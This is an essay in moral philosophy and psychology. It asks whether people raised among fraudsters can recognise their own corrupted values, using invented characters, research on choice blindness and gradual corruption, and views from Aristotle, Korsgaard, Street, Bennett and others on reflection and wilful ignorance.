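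These errors don't show that anyone forgot a firm conviction. Lowenthal and Loewenstein (2001) recount that the political scientist Philip Converse found people answering some survey questions almost at random from one occasion to the next, a pattern he called "non-attitudes". Someone who misremembers his 1973 view of a policy may never have had one, whereas Owen certainly had a view about robbing pensioners. Settled opinions also seem to change less. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) cites a large study in which party affiliation stayed the same over almost four decades and only a minority of individual attitudes fluctuated, in small steps. This is a reason to think that drift like Owen's is uncommon, although presumably few people in that study had moved in with fraudsters as he did.

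The effect Markus found is also too small to support the model. If Owen's memory of his earlier view shifted a little more than halfway to his present view, he would notice the change only a few months late. For the change to stay hidden for years, his memory would have to be much worse, or he would have to miss large differences.

FORRT's *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, an entry in an open register of replications, lists two failed attempts to replicate some psychologists' finding that people are especially quick to forget their own misdeeds. Such forgetting would help to explain Owen's case.

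### Moral opinions reversed on paper

People can miss large differences, at least on a questionnaire. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg recruited 160 people walking through a park and handed them a clipboard with twelve moral statements to rate from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism.

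When participants folded the first page over the back of the clipboard, a lightly glued slip of paper stuck to the clipboard and came off the page, exposing opposite versions of some statements. The ratings stayed the same, so someone who had agreed that mass surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked each person to read out and explain three answers, two of which they had reversed.

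Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own. Fifty-three per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once, in the judgement of three raters who did not know what that view had been. The reversals that people missed had moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People with more extreme answers were more likely to notice, but they still missed 31.4 per cent of the reversals at the very ends of the scale. Those who claimed to have strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else. (The published totals for noticed reversals don't quite add up, but neither group caught more than half.)

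Psychologists call this choice blindness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, report that researchers have replicated it across a variety of domains. The effects can last. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate the same political issues again a week later and found that their opinions had shifted towards answers they had never given. The shift was larger among people who had also come up with arguments for those answers.

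Hall and colleagues resist the idea that these people had no real opinions to begin with, because it would mean that half the Swedish population has no articulate views on the most visible moral issues of the day. But the questions were difficult, and knowing a subject seems to help people notice a reversal. Among politically active participants, those who rated topical issues caught more reversals on the spot than those who rated abstract principles. Presumably very few people would have defended a reversed answer to an easier question, such as whether it is wrong to swindle widows.

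The participants also had a false record in front of them, and it is reasonable to trust a form you filled in five minutes ago. Owen has no such form, but his wife tells him, "You were never squeamish about it. You told me that first winter they could afford it." If he believes her and starts looking for reasons why he said so, he is in much the same position as the participants, and may come to hold the opinion she attributed to him.

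### When wrongdoing becomes common

The model assumes that Owen's standard moves towards the standards of the people around him. One possible reason is that people judge things partly by comparison with what they have seen recently. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested this in seven studies. In the first, students looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each was blue. For some of them, blue dots became rarer after the first 200, and these students began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. The experimenters got the same result when they warned people that blue dots would become rarer, and even when they paid them to be consistent.

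In the last study, participants acted as an ethics board and judged 240 proposals for scientific experiments. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, the participants' idea of what was unethical expanded, and they rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Owen's situation is the opposite, because fraud has become more common around him. Levari and colleagues tested an increase only with coloured dots. As blue dots became more common, people became less likely to call a borderline dot blue. If moral judgement works the same way, Owen would stop counting small deceptions as dishonest once he saw large ones every day. That may well be true, but the ethics study tested only a decrease in wrongdoing, and people who become stricter as wrongdoing becomes rarer won't necessarily become more lenient as it spreads.

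Even the result with the dots is less secure than it first looked. In a March 2026 comment on FORRT's *Prevalence-induced concept change*, the researcher Lukas Röseler wrote that he had reproduced the first study from its original data, but that one of his students had failed to replicate it with new participants online. Research on medical images has also found that the effect depends on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), a large group of online volunteers judged pictures of skin lesions. When disease was rare and nobody told them whether they were right, they showed only a weak and statistically unreliable shift of the kind Levari and colleagues describe. With feedback, rarity made them *less* willing to call a lesion diseased. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) likewise notes that rarity can bias people in either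 direction.

Owen gets plenty of feedback, but it comes from his in-laws. They correct him when he calls something dishonest but never when he overlooks dishonesty. This could change what he counts as dishonest, whether or not the comparison effect is real.

### Small steps and sudden ones

One experiment seemed to show directly that people overlook slow change. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) showed 76 people pictures of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of how much money was in it. Participants could approve or reject each estimate. They earned more by approving high estimates, but risked a five-dollar penalty if a random check showed that an estimate they had approved was badly wrong. The jar always held about $10. Half the participants saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the eleventh. The other half saw estimates that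 stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14.

From the eleventh round on, both groups saw the same inflated estimates. The gradual group approved 52 per cent of them and the abrupt group 24 per cent. In a second study, with 74 people, the figures were 43 and 12 per cent. These participants then estimated the money in the jar themselves. The gradual group's estimates averaged $11.14 and the abrupt group's $10.23. The gradual group's own judgement seemed to have drifted, though nowhere near as far as $14.

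This is no longer good evidence for the model of slow change, though it would fit the model almost perfectly. In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, that it did not confirm the original result, and that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. His statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report on the data behind their joint papers. The site also records that Gino helped to collect the data for all four studies and that her co-author never had access to the raw data. FORRT's list of replications of findings from the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* also includes one failed attempt for this paper.

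Gino and Bazerman also studied how people react to other people's cheating, while *The Slippery Slope* (2015) looked at whether people's own cheating grows by small steps. According to figures quoted by Big Think, which appear to come from this research, half of the participants cheated in the first round, for 25 cents a problem, and 60 per cent cheated in the last, for $2.50 a problem. Among people who had no chance to cheat in the first two rounds, about 30 per cent cheated in the last.

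Nils Köbis and colleagues (2017) found the opposite with bribery. In one of their experiments, described in Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for a public project. Some could first invite an official to a banquet and later offer him a private holiday, which counted as severe bribery. Others could offer the holiday straight away. The odds of offering it were 4.82 times as high in the second group. If three in ten of the first group had offered the holiday, for example, about two in three of the second group would have. Three more experiments found a difference in the same direction.

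According to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, researchers had expected small steps to lead to worse behaviour because each one lets people keep believing they are moral. Köbis and colleagues suggest that a rare and tempting opportunity can be enough without those steps.

It isn't clear why the two sets of experiments gave different results. Cheating on puzzles is different from bribing an official, and a single banquet is not much of a gradual decline. Neither design shows much about whether people notice a change in their own standards. A student who offers the holiday straight away probably knows that it is a bribe, so sudden corruption could be common even if people are aware of it. Gradual corruption may still be the kind that people fail to notice. That is plausible, but the most direct evidence for it comes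 from a paper that one of its authors has disowned.

### Whether excuses remove knowledge

Owen also learns how to talk about the work. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term moral disengagement for the ways people keep their moral standards but avoid applying them to what they are doing. On his account, people normally hold back from breaking their own standards because they expect to feel guilty. If they can describe an act so that their standards don't seem to forbid it, they can do it without the guilt.

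People can hide a harm from themselves by renaming it. Nell's family says "place" instead of "take" when they talk about customers' money, and they call a man who has lost everything a "closed account". People can also shift the responsibility. Owen says he only keeps the books, Nell's father says the customers signed the forms, and Nell just rings the next number on the list. Or they can belittle the victims, as when the family calls them greedy old fools who would only have left the money to a cats' home.

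In UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Caution small ethical lapses lead to a slippery slope*, two of the researchers behind the 2015 study explain its results by saying that a person who has cheated a little may think that no one got hurt, or that everyone does it, and then feel fine about doing something slightly worse. Moore and Gino (2013) argue in a review that other people contribute by making moral questions easier to overlook and by supplying justifications. Owen didn't have to invent any of his excuses, because the family already had them when he arrived.

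On Bandura's account, most of this keeps people from thinking about what they know, but they still know it. Owen can say "placing" all day and still know that the customers will never get their money back. If an old friend asked him whether he was robbing people, he might hesitate and then say yes. That would make him like Tara with her third gin and tonic, who has the relevant belief but isn't thinking of it, and his corruption would not be unwitting.

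Some excuses do remove knowledge. If Owen comes to believe that the customers are all insured, he is factually ignorant. His ignorance is affected if he keeps it up by choosing not to find out, for example by never opening the complaints file. If he comes to believe that the customers deserve to lose their money, he is morally ignorant.

It can be hard to tell from outside whether a person's excuse hides a belief that his work is wrong or has replaced that belief. One clue is that people rarely make excuses for things they see nothing wrong with. A bookkeeper at a bakery doesn't tell people that he only keeps the books. If Owen keeps justifying himself when nobody has asked, he probably still suspects that the work is wrong. Another clue is whether he would accept the same excuse from someone else. If he would be furious at a stranger who cheated his mother and then pointed out that she had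 signed the form, he doesn't think a signature makes cheating acceptable. Neither clue is conclusive, since Owen may rehearse excuses only because he expects outsiders to object, and may be furious at the stranger only because the victim is his mother.

An excuse can also turn into a belief. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people who argued for an opinion they had never held moved towards it after a single session. Owen has been explaining for ten years why the customers have only themselves to blame. He may have first said it to quiet his conscience and later come to believe it.

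Nell's case is different because she learned the excuses before she had done anything that needed excusing. At five she heard that the family "places" money, said as matter-of-factly as that the baker sells bread. Her father may have chosen the word years earlier because "taking" bothered him. It helps him avoid thinking about something he knows, but Nell never knew it, and the word makes her less likely to find out. So a man who is not morally ignorant can raise a daughter who is, simply by using at home the euphemisms he uses in his own thinking.

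## Whether reflection can reveal bad values

At thirty, Nell watches a television programme about savings fraud and asks herself whether she is a good person. She thinks of her loyalty, of the nights she sat up with her aunt, and of the customers, who she believes were bound to lose their money to somebody. She decides that she is decent. She has considered the question seriously and honestly, but she could judge her values only by those same values.

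### The self-checking argument

Set out in steps, the worry runs as follows.

1. To find out whether her values are good, an agent has to judge them by some standard.
2. She chooses and applies that standard using values she already has.
3. If her upbringing corrupted her values, it may have corrupted the standard in the same way.
4. A corrupt standard can approve of corrupt values.
5. So an agent with bad values can pass her own test, just as an agent with good values can.
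6. So her passing is little evidence that her values are good.

Asking somebody else's opinion might not get Nell past Step 2, because she would still have to decide whom to ask and whether to believe the answer. If her family has taught her that only loyal people are worth listening to, she will ask a cousin, who probably shares the family's values.

Step 3 is the weaker one, because an upbringing rarely corrupts everything. Nell's family raised her to care about her aunt and despise people who cheat at cards, and either attitude could give her a reason to object to the fraud. Whether she does object depends on how well the family has explained away the contradictions. If she has learned that strangers don't deserve the same treatment as relatives, she can care about her aunt without seeing any conflict with her work. The test is useful if people with bad values fail it more often than people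 with good ones, but it becomes useless as the bad values grow more consistent.

The argument also applies to people whose values are fine. An honest nurse who examines her conscience and approves of it has passed a test that someone with bad values could also pass. She needs better evidence than her own approval, though this is no reason to think she is corrupt.

### A tyrant who passes

The extreme case is someone whose values are cruel and never conflict. The American philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined such a man and named him after the Roman emperor Caligula. This Caligula wants other people to suffer as much as possible. Since he also has all the facts and reasons without error, he will approve of himself however long he reflects.

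A moral realist will say that Caligula is wrong about what he has reason to do, and that reflection can't show him this because nothing he believes or wants would lead him to that conclusion. Some realists think that a clear-headed person simply sees that suffering is bad. They would have to say that Caligula lacks this ability and can't discover that he lacks it. On the realist view, then, the self-checking argument applies fully to him.

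The Humean constructivist Sharon Street accepts that Caligula is possible and draws a different conclusion. As Guardo describes her view in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, Caligula has conclusive reasons to torture people for fun. His reflection hasn't missed anything, because there is no further fact about his reasons for it to discover. The rest of us have every reason to lock him up, but those reasons depend on our values.

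*Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* considers the view that the moral truth is whatever a person would think at the end of reflecting. Reflection then seems unconstrained, since a person could arrive at "maximize bricks!" and make it the right answer by sticking to it. A Humean can reply that people often make mistakes of fact or consistency while reflecting, but can't say that someone who made none reached the wrong conclusion.

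Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian constructivist, denies that reflection could end there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out her argument. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act. They answer partly by considering the roles in which they value themselves, such as artist, citizen or friend. A role binds a person only if she endorses it on reflection, and Korsgaard thinks this requires testing it against principles that anyone could adopt. She also argues that people give their ends value by choosing them, so anyone who values anything must value the capacity to choose, in others as well as in herself. On her view, a Mafioso fails as a rational agent because he cannot justify his conduct on principles that everyone could share.

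If this is right, step 5 is false of anyone who reflects for long enough. Nell would ask why her loyalty to the family matters and find that the answer also forbids her to rob the widower. Korsgaard's critics object that a thing's value can depend on a condition that isn't valuable itself. Gold would be worth little if it weren't scarce, for example, but nobody values scarcity. Korsgaard replies that the principles she has in mind are part of what reasoning is, so they need no further backing. This reply depends heavily on her definition of reasoning, and Caligula could presumably keep making decisions in a way that doesn't meet it. Even if Korsgaard's argument works, it shows what perfect reflection would conclude, which Nell may not reach in the twenty minutes she spent reflecting before bed.

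Other constructivists look for the remedy in deliberation with other people. James Lenman wants people to rule out torture for fun by deliberating together over time. In the encyclopedia's summary of his view, a Caligula is a sign of political collapse, not of faulty reflection. Onora O'Neill argues that people tend to rely on assumptions they have no right to, so they must submit their reasoning to free and critical debate. On her view, only principles that everyone in the debate could follow survive it. A principle of deceiving people fails because it undermines the agency of the people deceived.

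This is a better answer to step 2, because a debate brings in standards other than the agent's own. But it works only if the right people take part. Nell has argued about the business many times at the kitchen table, where everyone lives on the proceeds and the widower has never had a chance to speak.

Street has since explored another argument that starts from the agent's own point of view. Every agent faces the loss of what she is attached to, and Street suggests that an ethics of compassion might be the best solution to that problem for every agent. If so, even Caligula might have a reason to change, although he would first have to see his own losses as that kind of problem.

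The imagined Caligula shows that consistent values can still be bad, at least if Korsgaard is wrong. But no real person is as consistent as he is, so the example can't show how often bad values survive reflection. Whether real wicked people are consistent is a psychological question, and Aristotle seems to have given two answers to it.

### Aristotle's two pictures of the vicious person

In Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says, in a well-known translation, that "vice is unconscious of itself". He is contrasting vice with akrasia, or weakness of will. An akratic person does something while believing that, all things considered, she should not do it. She knows that she is doing wrong, and she is sorry afterwards. Aristotle compares akrasia to epilepsy, which comes in fits, and vice to a chronic disease.

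The usual reading of Book VII is that the vicious person is principled and at peace. *Aristotle's Account of the Vicious* (Roochnik, 2007) sets out the evidence for this. The intemperate man chooses his pleasures, thinks he is right to pursue them, and feels no regret. He pursues excessive pleasures even when he hardly wants them, which suggests that he acts more on principle than on appetite. Aristotle also opposes vice to virtue and akrasia to self-control, and a vicious man who felt torn would resemble the akratic one. Terence Irwin adds that, for Aristotle, a decision rests on a wish, which belongs to the rational part of the soul. Since the vicious person acts on decision, he must be guided by reason, and his desires must agree with it.

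In Book IX, chapter 4, Aristotle describes bad people quite differently. Their souls are in conflict, and one part is pained while another is pleased. They are full of regret, they seek company to escape themselves, and some commit suicide.

David Bostock thinks that Aristotle's two accounts are inconsistent. Julia Annas agrees and suggests that Aristotle wrote the second one earlier. Thomas Brickhouse thinks they describe different stages: the man starts with a methodical plan for pleasure, his appetites grow until they wreck it, and he then regrets not having been more methodical. Roochnik objects that nothing in the text supports this story, and that such violent self-hatred doesn't sound like disappointment at being bad at vice. He accepts the inconsistency and forgives it, because he thinks it reflects both our horror at wicked people's calm and our longing to see them suffer for what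 they did.

Müller (2015), in *Aristotle on Vice*, argues that Aristotle consistently saw the vicious person as torn. In the temperate person, desire and reason agree, and in the self-controlled person they conflict but reason prevails. If Aristotle ranks characters by how well these parts agree, the worst character should have the least agreement. Müller also argues from the place of one Greek adverb. In the usual translation, the intemperate man thinks that he should always pursue the pleasure at hand, which sounds like a principle. Müller prefers to say that he is always thinking that he should pursue the pleasure at hand, which is only a habit of mind. On this reading, he has no settled idea of the good, and thinks it is health when he is ill and money when he is poor.

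Aristotle denies in Book VII that the vicious person feels regret, but insists in Book IX that she does. Müller argues that she enjoyed her actions and regrets only that they led to pain for her, not that they were wrong.

Müller also offers an explanation of why people don't notice their own vices. Most societies condemn vice, so a person with a worked-out conception of the good would realise that hers differed from everyone else's, while someone without one has nothing to compare with other people's views and never finds out. This explanation is ingenious, but it's the least convincing part of the case, because a person can know that others call something a vice, as Nell does from school, and simply think they are naive.

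On the principled reading, a vicious person who looks inward will find nothing wrong, because she feels no distress and acts in line with her principles. But she can at least state those principles, so someone else can challenge them. On Müller's reading, she feels plenty of distress, but it is a poor guide to what is wrong with her values. Similarly, a man can learn from a hangover that he drank too much for his own comfort, but not that he also insulted the waiter. Roochnik thinks the self-loathing in Book IX sounds more like remorse for terrible wrongs. If he is right, the distress would be a real clue to her vice, but it would be hard to explain how vice could be unconscious of itself.

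Nell doesn't fit either picture exactly. Müller suggests that a money-hungry operator of a Ponzi scheme who acts on principle is best understood as a perverted version of the self-controlled person, because she has to suppress her natural compassion for the people she is about to harm. That could describe Owen in his first winter with the family, and he could have noticed the effort of suppressing his compassion. Müller also allows that an ordinary vicious person might run such a scheme for years, provided she kept enjoying it. Nell does enjoy it, and so far she hasn't suffered for it. If the police took one of her cousins away, she would be miserable about losing the cousin, not about what she does.

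### Learning where her values came from

Nell might do better to ask how she got her values than whether she approves of them. Suppose she learns that the people who arranged her adoption first offered her to a schoolteacher and his wife, who changed their minds. If the couple had taken her, she would almost certainly think that selling false bonds is wicked. She thinks otherwise because of a decision that had nothing to do with right and wrong.

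In *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000), the philosopher G. A. Cohen describes noticing something similar about himself. He went to Oxford as a graduate student when he might have gone to Harvard. Most philosophers of his generation who trained at Oxford accepted a distinction between statements that are true because of what they mean and statements that are true because of how the world is, while most who trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen accepted it, and he suspected that he would have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him because students at both places could read the same arguments.

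It isn't obvious that he should have been disturbed. Roger White argues in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010) that learning what caused a belief is not in itself a reason to give it up. Such a discovery matters only when it is a sign of a more ordinary problem, for instance that the belief came from an unreliable source or that equally well-informed people disagree.

Katia Vavova's "Irrelevant Influences" (2018) proposes that a person should become less confident in a belief to the extent that she has good independent reason, meaning reason that doesn't rely on that belief, to think she is mistaken. Vavova contrasts this with a harsher rule, on which a person must give up a belief unless she has independent reason to think she is reliable about it. Nobody could satisfy the harsher rule for all beliefs at once, because checking memory requires perception, checking perception requires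 memory, and anyone who gives up both has nothing left to check with.

Nell learned from her parents that the number nine bus goes to the harbour and that a man who can't hold on to his money deserves to lose it. The test gives her reason to doubt only the second belief. To examine it, she has to set it aside and see whether anything else she knows suggests that her parents taught her something false. She knows that people with money at stake tend to misjudge what they are owed, because she watched her cousins divide up a legacy. She knows that her parents lived on the customers' money and would have told her that the customers deserved to lose it whether or not it was true. She also knows who opened the solicitors' letters. Together, these facts give her a good reason to doubt the belief without assuming that fraud is wrong. She has no comparable reason to doubt what her parents told her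 about the bus, since they gained nothing by misleading her about it.

Suppose the schoolteacher and his wife later adopted another girl, Ruth. Ruth believes that fraud is wrong, but she would have believed the opposite if she had grown up two streets away. If that were enough to undermine a belief, Ruth would have to doubt hers as much as Nell should doubt her own. Vavova's test doesn't require this, because Ruth's parents had nothing to gain from teaching her to be honest and probably lost a little by it. Nell might reply that schoolteachers like obedient children. That may be a reason to doubt some of what Ruth learned, but it is a much weaker reason to think that she is wrong about swindling widowers.

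Deciding what to set aside is the difficult part. Adam Elga, in "Reflection and Disagreement" (2007), discusses two friends who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about so many related questions that neither can set them all aside and still have an opinion about which friend is more likely to be right. Nell's belief about the customers is similarly tied to her views about pride, loyalty, old age and outsiders. If she sets aside only that belief, she will infer it again from the others, but if she sets aside all her values, she can no longer say what a bad moral teacher would be like. She has to keep some of her views and set others aside, and the best candidates to keep are claims that she and the widower would both accept, such as the remark about people with money at stake.

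Street uses the origin of values in a much broader argument, which starts from the claim that natural selection has had a tremendous influence on what human beings value. Suppose, as realists do, that moral truths are independent of us. If natural selection had nothing to do with those truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values matched them. If natural selection led us towards them, there ought to be scientific support for that, but a simpler explanation is that certain values helped our ancestors have children. Street concludes that we should give up realism and keep our values. A realist could borrow a reply from Vavova's work on evolution. People who may assume nothing about what is valuable can't tell whether evolution led us away from it, so the argument gives them no particular reason to think that they are wrong.

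Guardo points out that even Street's argument relies on norms of reasoning. One is that a person who accepts certain premises should accept what they make very likely. Guardo imagines a woman, Shannon, who follows this norm except where the conclusion would make her severely depressed, so she isn't committed to Street's conclusion. A family could raise a child rather like her. If Nell learned at home that decent people don't probe things that upset everyone, she could see all the evidence about her parents and feel no obligation to draw the conclusion. This may be worse for her than any single false belief about the customers, because it affects how she would deal with all such beliefs.

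Some philosophers think arguments from origins are weaker than they seem. Kurth, in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, discusses Gibbard's idea of an innocent mistake, in which a plan makes sense because it rests on a trusted person's advice but is incorrect because that person was a bad adviser. Nell's mistake might well be of this kind, and the remedy is to look into the adviser. Makin (2012), in *The Method of Moral Hypothesis*, argues that sceptical challenges from the origins of moral beliefs defeat only the sort of account of moral knowledge that the project of building moral theories depends on. If so, Nell should still be troubled by the facts about her parents, but not by the mere fact that her values have a history.

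All this leads Nell only to doubt. She could discover that her parents were unreliable teachers and still not know that the fraud is wrong, since unreliable teachers are sometimes right. But she now has a reason to open the letters and to talk to people who have no stake in the business. If she chooses not to, her ignorance becomes affected. It wasn't affected before, because she had no idea that there was anything to find out.

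### When feeling corrects doctrine

Huckleberry Finn also thinks about his upbringing, and it nearly leads him to betray Jim, the man he is helping to escape from slavery. Huck, a white boy in Mark Twain's novel, believes that helping Jim is stealing from the woman who owns him. In a scene that *Huck vs. JoJo* (Faraci and Shoemaker, 2014) quotes at length, Huck tries to excuse himself on the ground that he "was brung up wicked", but then reflects that he could have gone to Sunday school, where they would have taught him that people who do such things go to hell. He correctly sees that his upbringing shaped him, but he wrongly counts his willingness to help Jim among its bad effects.

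Huck writes a note telling Jim's owner where to find him, and feels clean of sin for the first time in his life. Before sending it, he remembers the journey. Jim used to stand Huck's watch as well as his own so that Huck could sleep, and was overjoyed when Huck came back out of the fog. Huck can't find a memory that would harden him against Jim. "All right, then, I'll go to hell," he says, and tears up the note.

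Huck fails his own moral test but does the right thing, saving Jim because something in him was not governed by his principles. Step 6 of the self-checking argument should therefore add that an agent's failing her own test is also not much evidence that her values are bad. Reflection never shows Huck that his principles are wrong, and he goes on believing that he should have turned Jim in.

Jonathan Bennett, in "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974), thinks sympathy keeps Huck from turning Jim in. By sympathy he means fellow feeling for a particular person, not a moral judgement. Huck's arguments all favour turning Jim in, but he acts on his feeling. Bennett thinks people should check their principles against their sympathies and be ready to revise the principles. Huck instead decides that he is no good at morality, and it doesn't occur to him that his morality could be improved. Bennett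 doesn't think people should always act on sympathy, since a parent may have to give a frightened child unpleasant medicine.

Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), gives Huck more credit. On her reading, the weeks on the raft have taught him to see Jim as a person much like himself, with hopes and fears of his own, although he never puts this into words. Jim's personhood is what makes it wrong to turn him in, and Huck is responding to it. He therefore has the *de re* awareness that matters, even though his *de dicto* beliefs about right and wrong are mistaken. If Arpaly is right, Huck's conduct rested on something he had learned, which made it more reliable than a surge of feeling that might have led him to help Jim one day and betray him the next.

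How much Nell can expect from her feelings depends on which reading is right. If Bennett is right, a pang of pity is a reason to re-examine her principles, though it could easily be a passing mood. If Arpaly is right, a reluctance she can't justify might be moral knowledge she can't yet put into words. She would do well to ask exactly what she is reluctant about.

Ordinary people seem to think well of such acts. Faraci and Shoemaker asked 168 people about Tom, a racist who believes he has a duty to humiliate black people but goes against his beliefs and helps a black man who has fallen. One group read that Tom grew up on an isolated island where people taught him this belief, and the other that he learned to respect everyone and chose racism as an adult. On a scale from one to seven, people rated Tom's praiseworthiness at 5.40 on average when he was raised on the island and 4.28 when he chose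 racism as an adult. Faraci and Shoemaker argue that people are responding to how hard it is to overcome such a childhood. The survey doesn't show how often people with Tom's upbringing stop to help.

Huck is also a character in a novel, and Twain could give him whatever feelings the plot required. Huck lived with Jim for weeks, owed him a good deal, and had nobody else on the raft to talk him out of helping him. Few people in his position would have those conditions. Nell, for example, knows the widower only as a voice, for perhaps forty minutes, and her uncle is at the next desk.

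Bad principles can also override sympathy. Bennett's example is Heinrich Himmler, who told SS generals in 1943 that they had seen heaps of corpses and yet remained decent, and that this had made them hard. He evidently expected them to feel something for the people they murdered, and he treated the feeling as a weakness to overcome. If a doctrine explains pity in advance, people can feel any amount of it and still believe the doctrine. Nell's family also prepares beginners for pity, telling them that everybody feels sorry for the first few and that it wears off.

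Reflection may not reveal Nell's bad values. Mencius thought compassion was innate, but any that remains in Nell would help only if it were strong enough for her to notice, and by twenty-five she feels only impatience when a customer weeps. If she followed Bennett's advice and checked her principles against her feelings, the two would agree, since the same people trained both.

Her feelings for her family are intact, but they could also mislead her. She would feel terrible about a cousin who might go to prison, and little about the man whose savings he took. If she let her strongest sympathies guide her, she would protect the cousin. Owen is better placed because he felt sick when he first read the accounts. If he can remember that feeling from before the family trained him, he can compare it with what he feels now.

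## How much people raised in wrongdoing know

Nell is invented, so she can be as ignorant as the example requires. Real people who grow up among wrongdoers also meet victims, hear from outsiders and sometimes read the news. It isn't obvious that any upbringing could leave them with no idea that something was wrong, and at least one philosopher has argued that no upbringing could.

### Choosing not to know

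The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams argued in 1994 that no culture makes people unable to know that their practices are wrong. Her argument, as Wieland sets it out in *Willful Ignorance* (2016), starts from the premise that anyone who can speak can negate any statement. A slaveholder who understands "there are slaves" also understands "there are no slaves", so he can imagine a society without slavery and ask whether his own should be like that.

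Moody-Adams thinks that much ignorance like the slaveholders' is affected, meaning that people choose not to know what they can and should know. Often they only have to avoid asking. Her examples include a torturer who calls a method "the parrot's swing", a banker who insists on not hearing how the bank makes its profits, a mother who doesn't ask how her son can afford expensive presents, and a university administrator who refuses to look into a complaint of harassment.

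Wieland points out that these people have different motives. The torturer and the banker want to carry on as before. The administrator would have to admit failing to prevent the harassment. The mother loves her son and doesn't want to learn that he deals drugs. Knowing would be inconvenient for all of them. By twenty-five Nell could have all of these motives, but she would have had the mother's first, because a girl of six badly wants her father to be a good man and doesn't yet worry about her livelihood.

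The argument from language is weak. Neil Levy objected in 2003 that people can imagine a possibility without having a reason to take it seriously. Nell can form the sentence "the number nine bus does not go to the harbour", but she has never had a reason to wonder whether it is true. Wieland agrees that Moody-Adams needs the stronger premise that people in every culture have access to a good reason to think their wrongful practices are wrong. That may be true, but it depends on what people in a particular time and place could see and hear, and facts about language can't establish it.

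### Ancient slaveholders

Michael Slote claimed in 1982 that ancient slave owners were "unable to see what virtue required in regard to slavery", largely because of the limits of their culture. Gideon Rosen later made a similar claim about a lord of the Hittites, who ruled much of what is now Turkey in the second millennium BCE. Rosen thinks that nobody objected to slavery on principle until late in antiquity, and that only a moral genius in the lord's position could have seen that it was wrong.

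Rosen may be right about the Hittites, but his claim is too strong for Greece. In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BCE, Aristotle reports that some people thought slavery unjust because it rested on force. He considered their view and decided that some people are slaves by nature.

Moody-Adams suggests that free Greeks had a motive not to examine slavery, because they benefited from it. In *Culture and Responsibility*, Benson replies that Aristotle had that motive and examined slavery anyway, so Benson thinks it at least as likely that he was unable to see the truth as that he avoided it. Slavery also hid some of the evidence, since an aristocrat who never worked beside slaves had little chance to find out what they were capable of. Moody-Adams could answer that self-interest can bias an inquiry as well as prevent one, and that Aristotle's argument was suspiciously convenient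 for slave owners. It is hard to see what evidence about Aristotle could settle this.

Benson gives a better example when he imagines a man born into slavery in Greece, whose owners raised him to think of himself as someone else's equipment, and who accepts that slavery is more or less justified. The man is hardly protecting a privilege. To question slavery, he would first have to see it as an arrangement that people could change, and almost everyone he knows treats it as a fact of life. Benson thinks it would be unreasonable to expect him to work out that slavery is wrong. But Benson doesn't infer that the man has no moral knowledge, because an upbringing can distort a person's judgement about one subject without affecting the rest.

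Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, is less willing than Slote or Rosen to assume that the slaveholder was blamelessly ignorant. He objects that the example leaves out too much about what the slaveholder thought. The slaveholder may never have considered whether slavery was wrong, or he may have considered it and reached the wrong answer. He may also have remained undecided and kept his slaves regardless, thereby taking a chance with other people's lives. Guerrero adds that someone acts *from* ignorance only if he would have acted differently had he known the truth. A man who would have kept his slaves anyway therefore didn't keep them from ignorance, though he may well have been ignorant.

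Why the truth was hard to reach also matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Guerrero returned to the slaveholder in 2017 to examine how different kinds of difficulty affect responsibility. Some truths are hard to reach because they require an insight that almost nobody has. Others are fairly easy to see, but people stand to lose something by admitting them. Rosen's moral genius overcomes the first kind of difficulty, while Moody-Adams's examples mostly involve the second.

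Ancient slaveholders probably faced some of each. The historian Noel Lenski, in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Slaves ‘a necessity’*, says that the ancients saw slavery as a necessity and not necessarily as a vice. Benson cites Bernard Williams's similar view that most Greeks thought slavery was neither just nor unjust, because they believed society could not survive without it. That belief is partly factual, and to correct it a Greek would have had to imagine an economy he had never seen. But free Greeks knew that slavery was bad for the slave, since they dreaded being captured and sold themselves. So they had a good deal of *de re* awareness, even if few concluded that slavery was wrong.

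### Signs that people half knew

Historians can't question a dead slaveholder, so they look for signs that he suspected the truth, such as secrecy. In the 1943 speech to SS generals, Himmler said that they would never speak in public about the murder of the Jews. People may hide something because they think it's wrong, or because they expect others to punish or misunderstand it. Himmler also called the murders a page of glory, and he may have thought that ordinary Germans were too soft to appreciate it. Nell's parents would hide the solicitors' letters from the police whatever they thought of the fraud. Secrecy therefore shows that people know others would object, but not that they know the objection is right.

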